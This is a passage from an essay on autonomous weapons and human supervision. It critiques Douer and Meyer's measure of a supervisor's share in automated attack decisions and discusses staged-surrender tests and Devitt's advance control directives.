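The supervisor's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the automation did, divided by the uncertainty before we know anything about the case. If he always accepts the software's recommendation, no uncertainty remains and his share is 0. His share is 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

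Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles and recommends attacking 900 of them. The supervisor cancels ten of those attacks and accepts every other recommendation. The uncertainty about whether a vehicle is attacked is about 0.50 bits, and knowing the software's recommendation reduces it to about 0.08 bits. The supervisor's share is the fraction that remains, about 16 per cent.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to decisions about autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low, even when the human officially has a major role. They concluded that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading. In later laboratory experiments, published in 2021, people classified objects with the help of automated systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. The main exception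 was people who were much worse at the task than the system. They relied on it less than they should have and so contributed more than was useful.

This is a good way to detect a supervisor who makes no difference, but it does not measure blame. The supervisor in the example would score 16 per cent whether the ten attacks he stopped were all against surrendered crews or he had pressed the abort button ten times at random. A supervisor who watches a crew surrender and deliberately lets the strike continue scores 0 if he never overrules the software, although he may be the guiltiest person involved.

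Better software can also lower the score. The munition in version two attacks every vehicle it finds. If it had a supervisor who sometimes aborted attacks, all the variation would come from him and his share would be 1. If the designers then made the munition recognise most surrenders, more crews would survive but his share would fall, so an army that tried to maximise the human share would choose worse weapons.

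Testing supervisors directly would be more useful. An army could stage surrenders during exercises without warning the supervisors, and count how many strikes they abort in time. If they stop 18 of 20, the army has some reason to rely on supervision and to hold a supervisor responsible for ignoring a surrender. If they stop three, whoever approves the weapon knows that supervision offers little protection, and cannot later blame the supervisor for failing to stop a strike.

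### Deciding in advance

Devitt's advance control directives, the contracts mentioned earlier, offer another approach when nobody can supervise the weapon. She took the idea from medicine, where a patient who is well can state in an advance care directive which treatments he would accept if he later became unable to decide. A commander would think through a mission beforehand, when he has time and advice, and record what the weapon may do when he cannot supervise it.

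The comparison is imperfect because a commander decides about other people, who have not consented, rather than about his own body as a patient does. A doctor can also interpret a directive when something unexpected happens. A munition will not infer what the commander would have wanted if the directive mentions raised hands and the crew hold up a cardboard sign instead.

Still, a directive could help by making the commander settle questions he might otherwise avoid, such as when the search ends, what happens if the link fails, and what the weapon does if it finds a crew who have surrendered. For a munition that can detect some surrenders, he could write that it must abort whenever it detects people on top of a vehicle. Designers would then have a clear requirement to test, and an investigator could tell whether the fault lay in the instruction or in the weapon.

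In version two, the commander would have to write and sign a truthful statement that the munition will attack a crew even if they surrender, because it cannot detect a surrender. Many commanders would probably refuse and choose a shorter search or a different weapon. One who signed might still not be guilty of a war crime, but he could hardly claim afterwards that nobody had decided what would happen to the crew.
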